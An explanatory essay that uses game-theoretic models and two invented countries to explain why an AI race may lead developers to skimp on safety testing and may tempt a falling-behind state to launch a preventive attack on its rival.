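# Free-riding and shifting power: two explanations of why an AI race is dangerous

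## Two reasons an AI race could end badly

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to be first to build much more capable artificial intelligence. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work humans do. Some competitors aim further, for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. A handful of American companies lead. Politicians in Washington tend to describe the race as one between the United States and China, but it is unclear how far Beijing shares the goal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

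Researchers who worry about an AI race often focus on one of two dangers. A developer in a hurry may neglect safety and cause an accident that harms everyone, or a state that is falling behind may attack its rival before the rival becomes too strong to resist. Two invented countries can illustrate both.

Suppose Ardia and Belmar are each about a year from finishing a powerful AI system, with Ardia a few weeks ahead. Proper testing would take four months. Ardia's developers know that if they stop to test, Belmar will finish first, and Belmar's developers know the same about Ardia, so both skip the tests. Ardia finishes, connects the system to its banks and its power grid, and discovers too late that the system pursues a goal nobody meant to give it. By then copies are running in both countries, and the blackouts hit Belmar as hard as Ardia, an outcome neither country wanted.

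Now suppose the developers in both countries run every test and the tests go well. This time Ardia is nine months ahead, and Belmar's government expects the finished system to give Ardia weapons and an economy that Belmar could never match. Ardia's president promises not to use the system against Belmar, and Belmar's leaders think she means it. But they also think that once Ardia has the system, she or her successor will gain by demanding more, and Belmar will have no way to refuse. So Belmar fires missiles at Ardia's data centres while it still can, and Ardia fires back.

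Nobody chose the accident, but Belmar decides to attack because it expects the system to work. Four months of testing would probably have prevented the accident. In the case of the attack, it would only have given Belmar four more months to strike.

### Companies and the states behind them

Most of the racers today are companies. The accident explanation fits both companies and states, since a company can skip safety work and a government can waive rules or hurry its laboratories along. The attack explanation is about states, because a company cannot go to war. A company might conceivably hack or sabotage a competitor, as the strategist Karl Mueller notes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), but it has no missiles, and courts and police can punish it. Companies matter to the attack explanation because they own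 the technology that one state fears and another protects.

That division is less clear in practice. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the objection that American companies build the most advanced AI, while only the American government could use it to threaten another country. It responds that the government already buys from these companies (it made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) and may develop closer ties with them. Rivals may also believe in a close link where none exists. The paper gives the example of Chinese military researchers, who treated AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. A firm that speeds up for purely commercial reasons could therefore alarm a foreign military.

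### Free-riding on a shared hazard

Ten households live in an old apartment building with bad wiring. Inspecting one flat costs its household $300 and cuts the building's expected fire losses by $1,000, a saving the ten households share equally. A household that orders an inspection therefore pays $300 and saves itself only $100, so nobody orders one. If all ten did, each would pay $300 and save $1,000.

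Economists call this free-riding, which means contributing too little to something that benefits everyone, because others share the benefit or the harm. The fire is a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that falls on everyone, whoever causes it. An untested AI system that could do damage across borders is also a shared hazard. A developer who delays a launch to test the system bears the whole loss from the delay, while the rest of the world gets most of the added safety.

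The problem is worse for racers than for neighbours, who are not competing for anything. A developer who pauses may also lose the first-mover advantage, which is what the winner gains over the loser. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that companies already cut corners for this reason. He writes that in 2025 outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks with a new model before release, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held finished models back for many months. He grants that better testing methods explain part of the change. His evidence fits the free-riding explanation but does not prove it, since a firm might also hurry because it thinks its product is safe.

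Economists have modeled how much safety such racers will choose. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simple model in which two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and a country that accelerates alone is more likely to do so. If either accelerates, both face the risk of a catastrophe.

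The numbers in this example are invented. The winner of the race gets 12 points and the loser gets 2. If Ardia and Belmar make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one of them rushes, it wins four times out of five. Suppose first that the risk of disaster lowers each country's expected result by 1 point whenever either one rushes. Each cell lists Ardia's expected result first.

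| | Belmar tests | Belmar rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ardia tests** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **Ardia rushes** | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

If Belmar tests, Ardia gets 9 by rushing and 7 by testing. If Belmar rushes, Ardia gets 6 by rushing and 3 by testing. Rushing is better for Ardia either way, and the same is true for Belmar, so both rush and get 6 each when they could have had 7 by testing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, rushing) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

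Now let the risk of disaster cost each country 5 points and leave everything else alone.

| | Belmar tests | Belmar rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ardia tests** | 7, 7 | −1, 5 |
| **Ardia rushes** | 5, −1 | 2, 2 |

Ardia does best to test if Belmar tests (7 against 5) and to rush if Belmar rushes (2 against −1). This is a coordination game, in which each side does best to match the other's choice. Two cautious countries can stay cautious as long as each is confident that the other will.

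Rushing alone raises a country's expected winnings by 3 points, all at its rival's expense. If the country's own share of the disaster is below 3, it faces a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 3, a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues make the large assumption that both countries estimate the disaster equally, which they list among the limits of their model. If the estimates differ, one government's doubts about the danger can lead both to rush. For example, if Ardia puts the loss at 5 and Belmar puts it at 1, Belmar will rush whatever Ardia does, and Ardia, expecting this, will rush too.

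The shared cost in the free-riding explanation includes accidents and also instability between great powers that ends in conflict. This treats war as one more thing that could go wrong when development moves too fast. That may be a reasonable way for a government to add up the risks when deciding how fast to go, but it doesn't explain why someone would order a missile launch knowing it will be ruinous.

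### Why war needs explaining

The political scientist James Fearon starts his much-cited article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) from the observation that wars destroy things both sides value, and that both sides know this beforehand. Whatever the outcome, they would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting. To explain why a state fought, one therefore has to say why it didn't take a deal instead, not just that it expected to gain. Most later work on AI and preventive attack relies on this article.

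Fearon gives the example of two parties who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them ($50 less the $20 cost), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. The set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting is called the bargaining range, and it exists because fighting is wasteful. The argument holds only if neither party likes risk and the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks both conditions usually hold between states.

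One reason rational leaders miss the bargaining range is that they hide or exaggerate their strength and their willingness to fight, and so misjudge each other. This could well happen with AI, whose capabilities, as Rendall and colleagues point out, are much harder to count than planes or missiles. Ardia and Belmar are concerned with a different explanation, the commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides know everything. A deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it.

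Suppose the $100 from earlier is up for division every year, and that a fight would be even this year but Ardia would be sure to win one next year. Ardia can offer Belmar a generous split today, but next year it can take everything back, and no higher court can stop it. If the prize matters for long enough, Belmar may prefer an even chance of winning it now to one good year followed by a string of bad ones. This can happen even if Ardia isn't wicked and Belmar doesn't expect an invasion. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears being attacked.

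Advanced AI could be an extreme case of this if it produced a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Under Patell and Guest's stricter definition, the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across every kind of power and can keep doing so indefinitely. A state in that position could break any earlier promise and suffer little for it. Patell and Guest consider it far from clear that AI could ever confer such a lead, and Fearon himself, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would let anyone safely invade a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. But the weaker side's motive to attack depends on what its leaders expect, and they may expect the worst on little evidence.

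### Preventive war and preemptive attack

A state starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to be stronger later. It launches a preemptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike and there is an advantage in striking first. Belmar's missile strike in the invented case was preventive. It would have been preemptive if Belmar's satellites had shown Ardia fuelling missiles for a launch that night.

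Fearon compares preemption to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Their payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, and meeting every day doesn't help, because a man who is shot in the back can't retaliate later. Like prevention, preemption is a commitment problem, but it comes from the advantage of shooting first and can arise between two sides whose strength never changes. Prevention requires one side to be growing stronger relative to the other. Fearon judges that preventive motives have been more common and more important in history.

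Writers on AI often confuse preemption with prevention. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns of a "preemptive war" in which a state uses force to stop another from achieving AI capabilities that it regards as an intolerable future threat. By the usual definitions that is prevention, and Mueller, also in that volume, calls much the same thing preventive attack. Besides war, Mueller's term covers cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers, some of which a state might carry out in the hope that nobody could prove who did it.

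The distinction matters in practice because good evidence that no strike is coming should calm a government tempted to preempt, but does little to reassure one that already believes this and is worried about its position in five years.

### Both can be true

The accident and attack explanations can both be true. Ardia could persuade Belmar not to attack and still lose control of the AI it built. Rendall and colleagues count war and loss of control over AI as separate risks of the same race, alongside the older risk of being overtaken. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a state that wants to win a race to superintelligence must first avoid a great-power war, then keep control of the system, and then keep the people who control it from gathering too much power at home.

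The dangers can also make each other worse. If Ardia believes that Belmar may strike before the system is ready, it has a reason to finish sooner, and it could save four months by skipping the tests. If an accident followed, it would look like carelessness, even though Ardia skipped the tests because it feared an attack.

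## Why racing developers spend too little on safety

People who say that AI developers free-ride on safety may mean either of two things. Some developers may skip safety research because they expect another laboratory to do it and publish the results. Others may skip it because they could lose the race in the months it takes. An outsider sees too little safety work either way, and may not be able to tell the motives apart until a rival becomes more careful. A developer that was relying on others will then do even less safety work, because others are doing more, while one that was skipping it to keep up can do more.

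### Whose caution counts

How much Ardia can rely on Belmar depends on how their separate efforts combine. Suppose for now that the two countries are not racing and only want to avoid a disaster in which each would lose 20 points. A country loses 3 points for each month of safety work it does. Without any safety work, the chance of disaster is 60%. One month lowers it to 40%, and a second lowers it to 30%. The first month therefore reduces each country's expected loss from disaster by 4 points, and the second reduces it by 2.

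If only the two countries' total months of safety work matter, Ardia will do a month when Belmar does none, because it loses 3 points and saves 4. Once Belmar has done a month, Ardia would lose 3 points and save only 2 by doing another, so it does nothing, although that second month would have saved the two countries 4 points in total. Published research works roughly like this, because a rival can read it too. Ardia has even less reason to work on safety if only the most careful country's effort counts, as when one laboratory finds a reliable way to shut down a misbehaving system and everyone copies it.

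The opposite happens if the danger depends on the least careful country, perhaps because a system that escapes from either one will damage both. Ardia's month then achieves nothing unless Belmar does one as well. If Belmar does, Ardia's month lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%, which is worth a month. Ardia matches Belmar's caution even though there is no prize in this example, so a developer that becomes more careful when its rivals do was not necessarily racing. AI probably involves both kinds of danger. Safety research by different developers mostly adds up, but the danger from releasing systems depends more on the least careful developer, since ten laboratories can test thoroughly and still suffer from what the eleventh releases.

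The free-riding explanation assumes that the harm one developer causes spreads to others. In *To regulate or not*, a 2019 model of an AI race with many steps, developers who ignore safety procedures move faster but risk a setback that wipes out only their own gains. They therefore have no shared hazard to free-ride on.

### Safety against speed

The best-known model of an AI race leaves out shared safety research and focuses on the prize. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance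 of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors exclude values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

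Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill decides the race. When it is small, a team can easily overtake by dropping precautions. Consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. They all choose the same safety level s, and each wins one time in n. If one team lowers its safety by a sliver ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the sliver brings in εse/µ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at s = µ/(en). That gives

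risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(en),

or no risk at all once µ is at least en.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it cuts safety just far enough to discourage the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by 0.2 and the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the runner-up must lower its own safety level to s − 0.2, which is both its chance of building a working AI and its expected payoff. If the runner-up accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = 0.2/e. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%.

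In the remaining case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Its safety level is then its capability divided by (en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. The table shows the chances of disaster calculated from the formulas when µ is 1.5.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
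| **Five teams, e = 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but it can make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. When the importance of skill (µ) is 6 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

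Surprisingly, the race in this model is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to that condition, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies now compare their AI systems on the same public tests, so they know much more, which in this model makes the race more dangerous. But each team in the model sets its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. The model therefore leaves out one of the main reasons to know about a rival, which is to notice when it breaks a promise.

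*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies, each of which cuts safety to improve its chances of winning and so encourages its competitors to do the same.

### Leaders and laggards

When everyone's capability is public, a narrow lead means low safety, so a neck-and-neck race is the most dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft marked as preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that the opposite can also be true. In their model, two states learn about a technology at an uneven pace that depends partly on luck. Each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which again measures enmity and lies between 0 and 1.

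If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much hope, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader, it gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand, and the race becomes safer once it has caught up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those level with the leader may run fairly if officials are likely to catch cheats, but a runner slightly behind may see a short cut as the only way to win. Researchers have begun to look for this effect in laboratory studies such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

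The draft also explains how safety research can backfire. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if doing so carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Reducing the risk of each deployment from just over 20% to just under 17% makes the race more dangerous, because both states start using a technology they had been avoiding. Further improvements do reduce the danger. These figures describe the least risky way the two states could play the game, and the exact percentages mean little because they depend on the chosen numbers. But a safety researcher whose results make a risky system just safe enough to launch should at least consider that they may increase the overall danger.

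### The prize and the shared harm

Armstrong's teams choose how careful to be on a sliding scale, but in the game that Abraham and colleagues devised at the research organisation RAND, Ardia and Belmar could only test or rush. The outcome depended on whether a country would gain more from being the only one to rush than it would lose in the disaster. The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let the winner get A and the loser B, let both lose c if either country rushes, and let x, which is less than a half, be the chance that a careful country wins against one that rushes.

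If both test, each expects the average of A and B. If Ardia rushes while Belmar tests, Ardia's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 − x. That adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected result and costs it c. If Belmar is already rushing, Ardia's chance of winning is x if it tests and 0.5 if it rushes, so rushing again adds (0.5 − x)(A − B). This time it costs nothing, because Ardia pays c in any case. So rushing is always the best reply to a rival that rushes. Against a rival that tests, it pays only if

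(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and when c is the larger it is a coordination game.

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. The gain from rushing is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives the expected results for a harm below 16 and a harm above it, with Ardia's result listed first.

| | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both test** | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| **Only Ardia rushes** | 66, 34 | 46, 14 |
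| **Both rush** | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |

When c is 10, both countries rush and get 50. When c is 30, they still rush if each expects the other to, and then they get only 30, much less than in the prisoner's dilemma.

Testing always lowers Ardia's expected winnings by 16 points, and it prevents the harm c only if Belmar tests too. Ardia should therefore test if the chance that Belmar tests is more than 16/c, which is 53% for c = 30 and 16% for c = 100. When the shared danger is greater, a country should test even if it is less sure that its rival will.

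Oddly, under these payoffs both countries still lose c if Ardia tests, Belmar rushes and Ardia wins, even though the AGI was built carefully. That makes sense if rushing does damage during the race, say because Belmar's half-tested systems leak to criminals or its hurry causes a military crisis. It makes less sense if the danger comes from the finished AGI, since only the winner builds one, and here the winner was careful.

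Suppose instead that the harm occurs only if a country that rushed wins. If Belmar is careful, Ardia's rushing then causes the harm seven times in ten rather than every time, so Ardia does better to rush until c reaches 16/0.7, or about 23. More values of c therefore produce a prisoner's dilemma. But Ardia's caution now does some good even if Belmar rushes, because three times in ten Ardia wins and both countries avoid the harm. Once c passes 16/0.3, or about 53, Ardia does better to test regardless of what Belmar does, which no amount of harm could bring about in the original game. Abraham and colleagues say their result could change if the danger were greater when both countries rush than when one does, as it is in this version. They also consider that rushing might cause small accidents and a public backlash, and so fail to win the race.

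### When the harm drops out of the decision

In the original game, the size of the harm makes no difference to a country whose rival is rushing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) builds a theory of the AGI race on that fact. Its model has two players who can each deploy AGI, a winner who gets nearly everything, and a catastrophe that falls equally on both. Tan uses "preemption" as economists usually do, to mean deploying before the other player does, and nobody in the model attacks anyone.

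Suppose that AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it, that deployment costs 10, and that the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe in which each player loses 200, so each player's expected loss from catastrophe is 40. A player who deploys first expects 0.8V − 40 − 10, and a player who lets the other go first expects −40. Since both face the same expected loss of 40, deploying first is better than going second when V exceeds 12.5, but it is profitable only when V exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where each player rushes to deploy despite expecting a loss. At V = 40, for example, a player expects −18 from going first and −40 from going second. If each player would lose 400 in a catastrophe instead of 200, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

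Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. A government that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive as long as its enemy also refrains, and more destructive weapons give it more reason to hold back. He argues that a player who holds back in the AGI race suffers the catastrophe anyway.

That depends on the other player deploying immediately. The comparison is between going first and going second, and leaves out the possibility that neither goes, in which case neither would lose anything. Tan's defense is that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race starts, while he describes one already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. This is reasonable, but it means the model doesn't show that a player will race when it has good reason to think its rival would wait. The model also compares the players at a single moment. Tan assumes that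 AGI becomes safer the longer developers work on it, but leaves for later research when it would be best to deploy.

The harm no longer cancels out once the players disagree about who is more competent. Suppose Ardia thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and Belmar's has a 75% chance. Going first then lowers the expected harm to Ardia by 5% of 200, or 10 points. That covers the cost of deployment, so Ardia would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls these 10 points the saviour premium. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers who are most afraid of AGI may also be the most determined to build it first. By the same formula, a developer that thought its rival more competent than itself would have a reason to let the rival go first, and that reason would get stronger as the stakes rose.

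### Racing and pacing

In Tan's model a player cannot reduce the danger by holding back. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) assumes that the leading firm can. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a speed of 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger as long as the leading firm's AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the risk generally grows the further the AI goes. The weaker firm's AI adds no risk.

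A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Its capability grows at a rate of 1 if it races and g if it keeps pace with safety. Suppose that α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and that disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever the leading firm is beyond the safe level. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow half as fast. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate, or (1 − g)(α − β) in general. If λ is less than that, only racing is stable, because a firm does better by racing even if its rival follows.

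A firm facing a rival that will race no matter what gives up more by slowing to the safe speed. Its rival's progress cuts into its profits either way, so it loses the whole (1 − g)α, which here is 1. If λ is more than 1, slowing down for a while is worth even that loss, and permanent racing can no longer be stable. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, there are two stable outcomes, in which both firms race or both pace, depending on what they expect each other to do. Both would rather pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In an example that Fudenberg and Koh work out, a slight leader that slows until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by continuing to race.

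High risk deters racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Tan's, because the models make different assumptions about what happens when the leader stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping lowers the danger at once, because the rival behind is harmless until it catches up. In Tan's, the leader gains nothing by stopping, because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. A leader well ahead of its competitors is closer to the first situation, and a leader with several rivals a few weeks behind is closer to the second.

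Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of information about rivals. They consider firms that can hide their progress until they release a model. At g = 0.5, a firm that secretly races for six months while its rival paces gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. Secret racing is more tempting the longer progress can stay hidden, and for risks in the middle range, pacing breaks down once that delay passes a certain length. Information about a rival is dangerous if a team can use it only to decide how much safety to give up, as in the 2013 model, but helpful if a firm can use it to respond to cheating.

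The two firms in the model care only about lost profits. If they also cared about the people a disaster would kill, pacing would be easier to sustain. Pacing also has to start early enough. If capability is already too far ahead of safety, both firms do better to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and expose them to too much risk in the meantime.

### How much is the prize and how much the shared hazard?

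Gan tries to measure the two motives separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). In the model, three AI labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The share for safety stays at 5%, and each lab chooses how much to put into capability. The model starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is none, the labs compete for a prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning but does not guarantee it.

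Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the accumulated risk before a lab will accept it, and calls this the hurdle. If one rule bound all three labs, the hurdle would be 0.25%, the cost of receiving their money a month later. A lab that decides for itself counts only a third of the risk its research adds, because the other two labs bear the rest, so its hurdle triples to 0.75%. Delay also reduces its chance at the prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points. The total is about 8.3%, some 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

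The prize therefore seems to explain nearly all of the race, but Gan cautions that this follows largely from how he set up the model. He took the length of the race and the risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. He then adjusted how much the prize depends on speed until racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability, as he had assumed they do. The calculation does show that the shared hazard couldn't by itself produce a race that fast.

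He also removes each motive in turn and works out what the labs would do.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing labs** | 50% | 75% |
| **Each lab counts all the risk it adds, but speed still helps win the prize** | 3.1% | 33% |
| **Speed doesn't help win the prize, but each lab counts a third of the risk it adds** | 0.33% | 12% |
| **One rule for all three labs** | 0.06% | 6% |

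Gan's common rule would lower the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points and lengthen the race to 69 months. Removing the reward for speed accounts for 91% of that improvement (63 points) if it happens first, but only 39% if the labs start counting the whole risk first. The order matters because each motive strengthens the other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the risk it creates will take three times as much risk for the same improvement in its odds of winning. Averaged over both orders, removing the reward accounts for 65% of the improvement, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%. The rule is the best one only for the labs. Gan's calculation leaves out what customers gain from AI and any harm to people outside the labs, and counting that harm would favour an even slower pace.

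Part of the benefit of more safety work is lost, much as Stafford and colleagues would expect. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs would put the other 75% into capability, and the probability of catastrophe would still be about 54%. For a similar reason, Gan doubts that the White House accord of September 2026 will slow anyone down. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

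Gan's model also suggests that a developer racing for a prize may not slow down when a rival does. If one of three labs slows slightly, the other two become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but each extra month of speed also raises their odds by more than before, which is a reason to hurry. If the prize is big enough, the first effect is stronger. With the numbers Gan uses, the two effects cancel exactly, so the other labs don't respond to a slight slowdown. They do slow down if one lab drops all the way to the pace a common rule would set, but by much less than that lab.

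## Why a state may attack before its rival grows stronger

In principle, Ardia could pay Belmar not to attack, using part of what both would save by avoiding a war. Suppose the two countries divide an income of 1 a year, perhaps from a disputed region, and Ardia would win a war with probability p. The winner would keep all the income permanently, but war would reduce it by a fraction d, the cost of war. Fighting is then worth p(1 − d) a year to Ardia and (1 − p)(1 − d) to Belmar. These add up to 1 − d, while peace leaves the whole 1 to share, so the bargaining range is d wide. If Ardia would win 30% of the time and war would destroy a tenth of the income, fighting is worth 0.27 a year to Ardia and 0.63 to Belmar. Both do better at peace if Ardia gets more than 0.27 and less than 0.37.

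Fearon thought this range could vanish if the prize can't be divided or if leaders enjoy a gamble, but the political scientist Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that it never does. If the region can't be split, war is a lottery that Ardia wins 30% of the time and that destroys a tenth of the prize. Drawing lots at the same odds would destroy nothing, so even a leader who likes gambling should prefer it. But whoever lost the draw could refuse to hand over the region. Similarly, two firms in a contract dispute might save money by going to an arbitrator instead of a court, but the loser could still sue afterwards.

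### The most a rising state can promise

Now suppose that Ardia's chance of winning will rise from 30% to 70% next year and stay there. This power shift, Δ, is 0.4. War still destroys a tenth of the income. Each country values a payoff next year at δ = 0.9 times the same payoff this year, so an income of 1 every year forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, or 1/(1 − δ) in general.

If Belmar attacks now, it expects 0.63 a year, or 6.3 in total, and Ardia expects 2.7. A permanent split of 65 to 35 in Belmar's favour would give them 6.5 and 3.5, so both would prefer it to war. But next year Ardia will be able to get 0.63 a year by fighting, so it won't keep accepting 0.35.

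Ardia can make a smaller offer that Belmar has reason to believe. It can hand over all of this year's income, which is worth 1. From next year Ardia will insist on at least 0.63 a year, leaving Belmar at most 0.37 a year, which is worth 3.33 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 4.33 to Belmar, and since attacking is worth 6.3, Belmar attacks.

The same comparison in symbols has Belmar's result from attacking on the left and its best possible peace on the right:

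(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

(1 − p)(1 − d) + δ(p + Δ)(1 − d) > 1.

The first term is what Belmar can get each year by fighting now. The second is what Ardia can get by fighting next year, reduced slightly because it comes later. When the two add up to more than 1, no division can satisfy both countries. If they are very patient, so that δ is close to 1, the inequality becomes

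Δ(1 − d) > d.

Belmar attacks if the share of the surviving income it would lose by waiting is larger than the share that war destroys. Ardia's starting strength p doesn't affect this condition, so a rise from 10% to 50% is as dangerous as one from 50% to 90%. Belmar's patience matters because Ardia can be generous for only one year. With the numbers above, Belmar would accept the one generous year and keep the peace if it valued next year's income at less than about 59% of this year's.

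German and Austrian leaders faced a similar problem before the First World War. They feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and unsettle the Austro-Hungarian Empire, even if it never attacked. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a somewhat bolder Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn to pursue one whatever its wider aims. Fearon doesn't blame the war on this problem alone. German leaders seem to have hoped in July 1914 that Russia would back down, so fear of Russian growth probably made them more willing to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

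A state may also fear a rival's economic leverage. Fearon describes the war over Kuwait in 1991 as an attempt to stop Iraq from gaining control of so much oil that the United States would have had to bargain with it from a weak position.

Powell, in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), finds the same problem inside countries. In one model, the rich launch a coup during a recession, when they have less to lose from one. The poor majority would promise years of low taxes to prevent it, but the rich can't rely on that promise, because the recession will probably end soon, and the threat of a coup with it. In a model of civil war, rebels fight while the government is temporarily weak, because they expect it to take back its concessions once it recovers. In each of these cases, the weaker side can't concede enough at once, and it will have no reason to keep conceding when it is stronger. The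 problem wouldn't arise if relative strength never changed. Two patient rivals could then keep to a deal, because if both preferred it to fighting this year, both would still prefer it next year.

### How costly the war has to be

The table compares a war that destroys 10% of the income with one that destroys 30%. In both, Ardia's chance of winning rises from 30% to 70%, and the countries are so patient that the first year's payment hardly counts.

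| Yearly share of the income | War destroys 10% | War destroys 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **Belmar's result from attacking now** | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| **The least Ardia will accept next year** | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| **The most Ardia can leave to Belmar** | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| **Δ(1 − d) compared with d** | 0.36 > 0.1 | 0.28 < 0.3 |

Belmar attacks if war destroys 10%. If war destroys 30%, Ardia can leave Belmar slightly more than it would get by fighting, so the two can stay at peace.

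Rearranging the condition shows that a shift in power causes war when it exceeds d/(1 − d). If war destroys a tenth of the income, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys a fifth, the rise has to exceed 25 points, and if it destroys two fifths, 67 points. At half, the rise would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. If the two sides start evenly matched, Ardia's chance of winning can rise by only 50 points, so no shift can cause war if war would destroy a third or more of the income.

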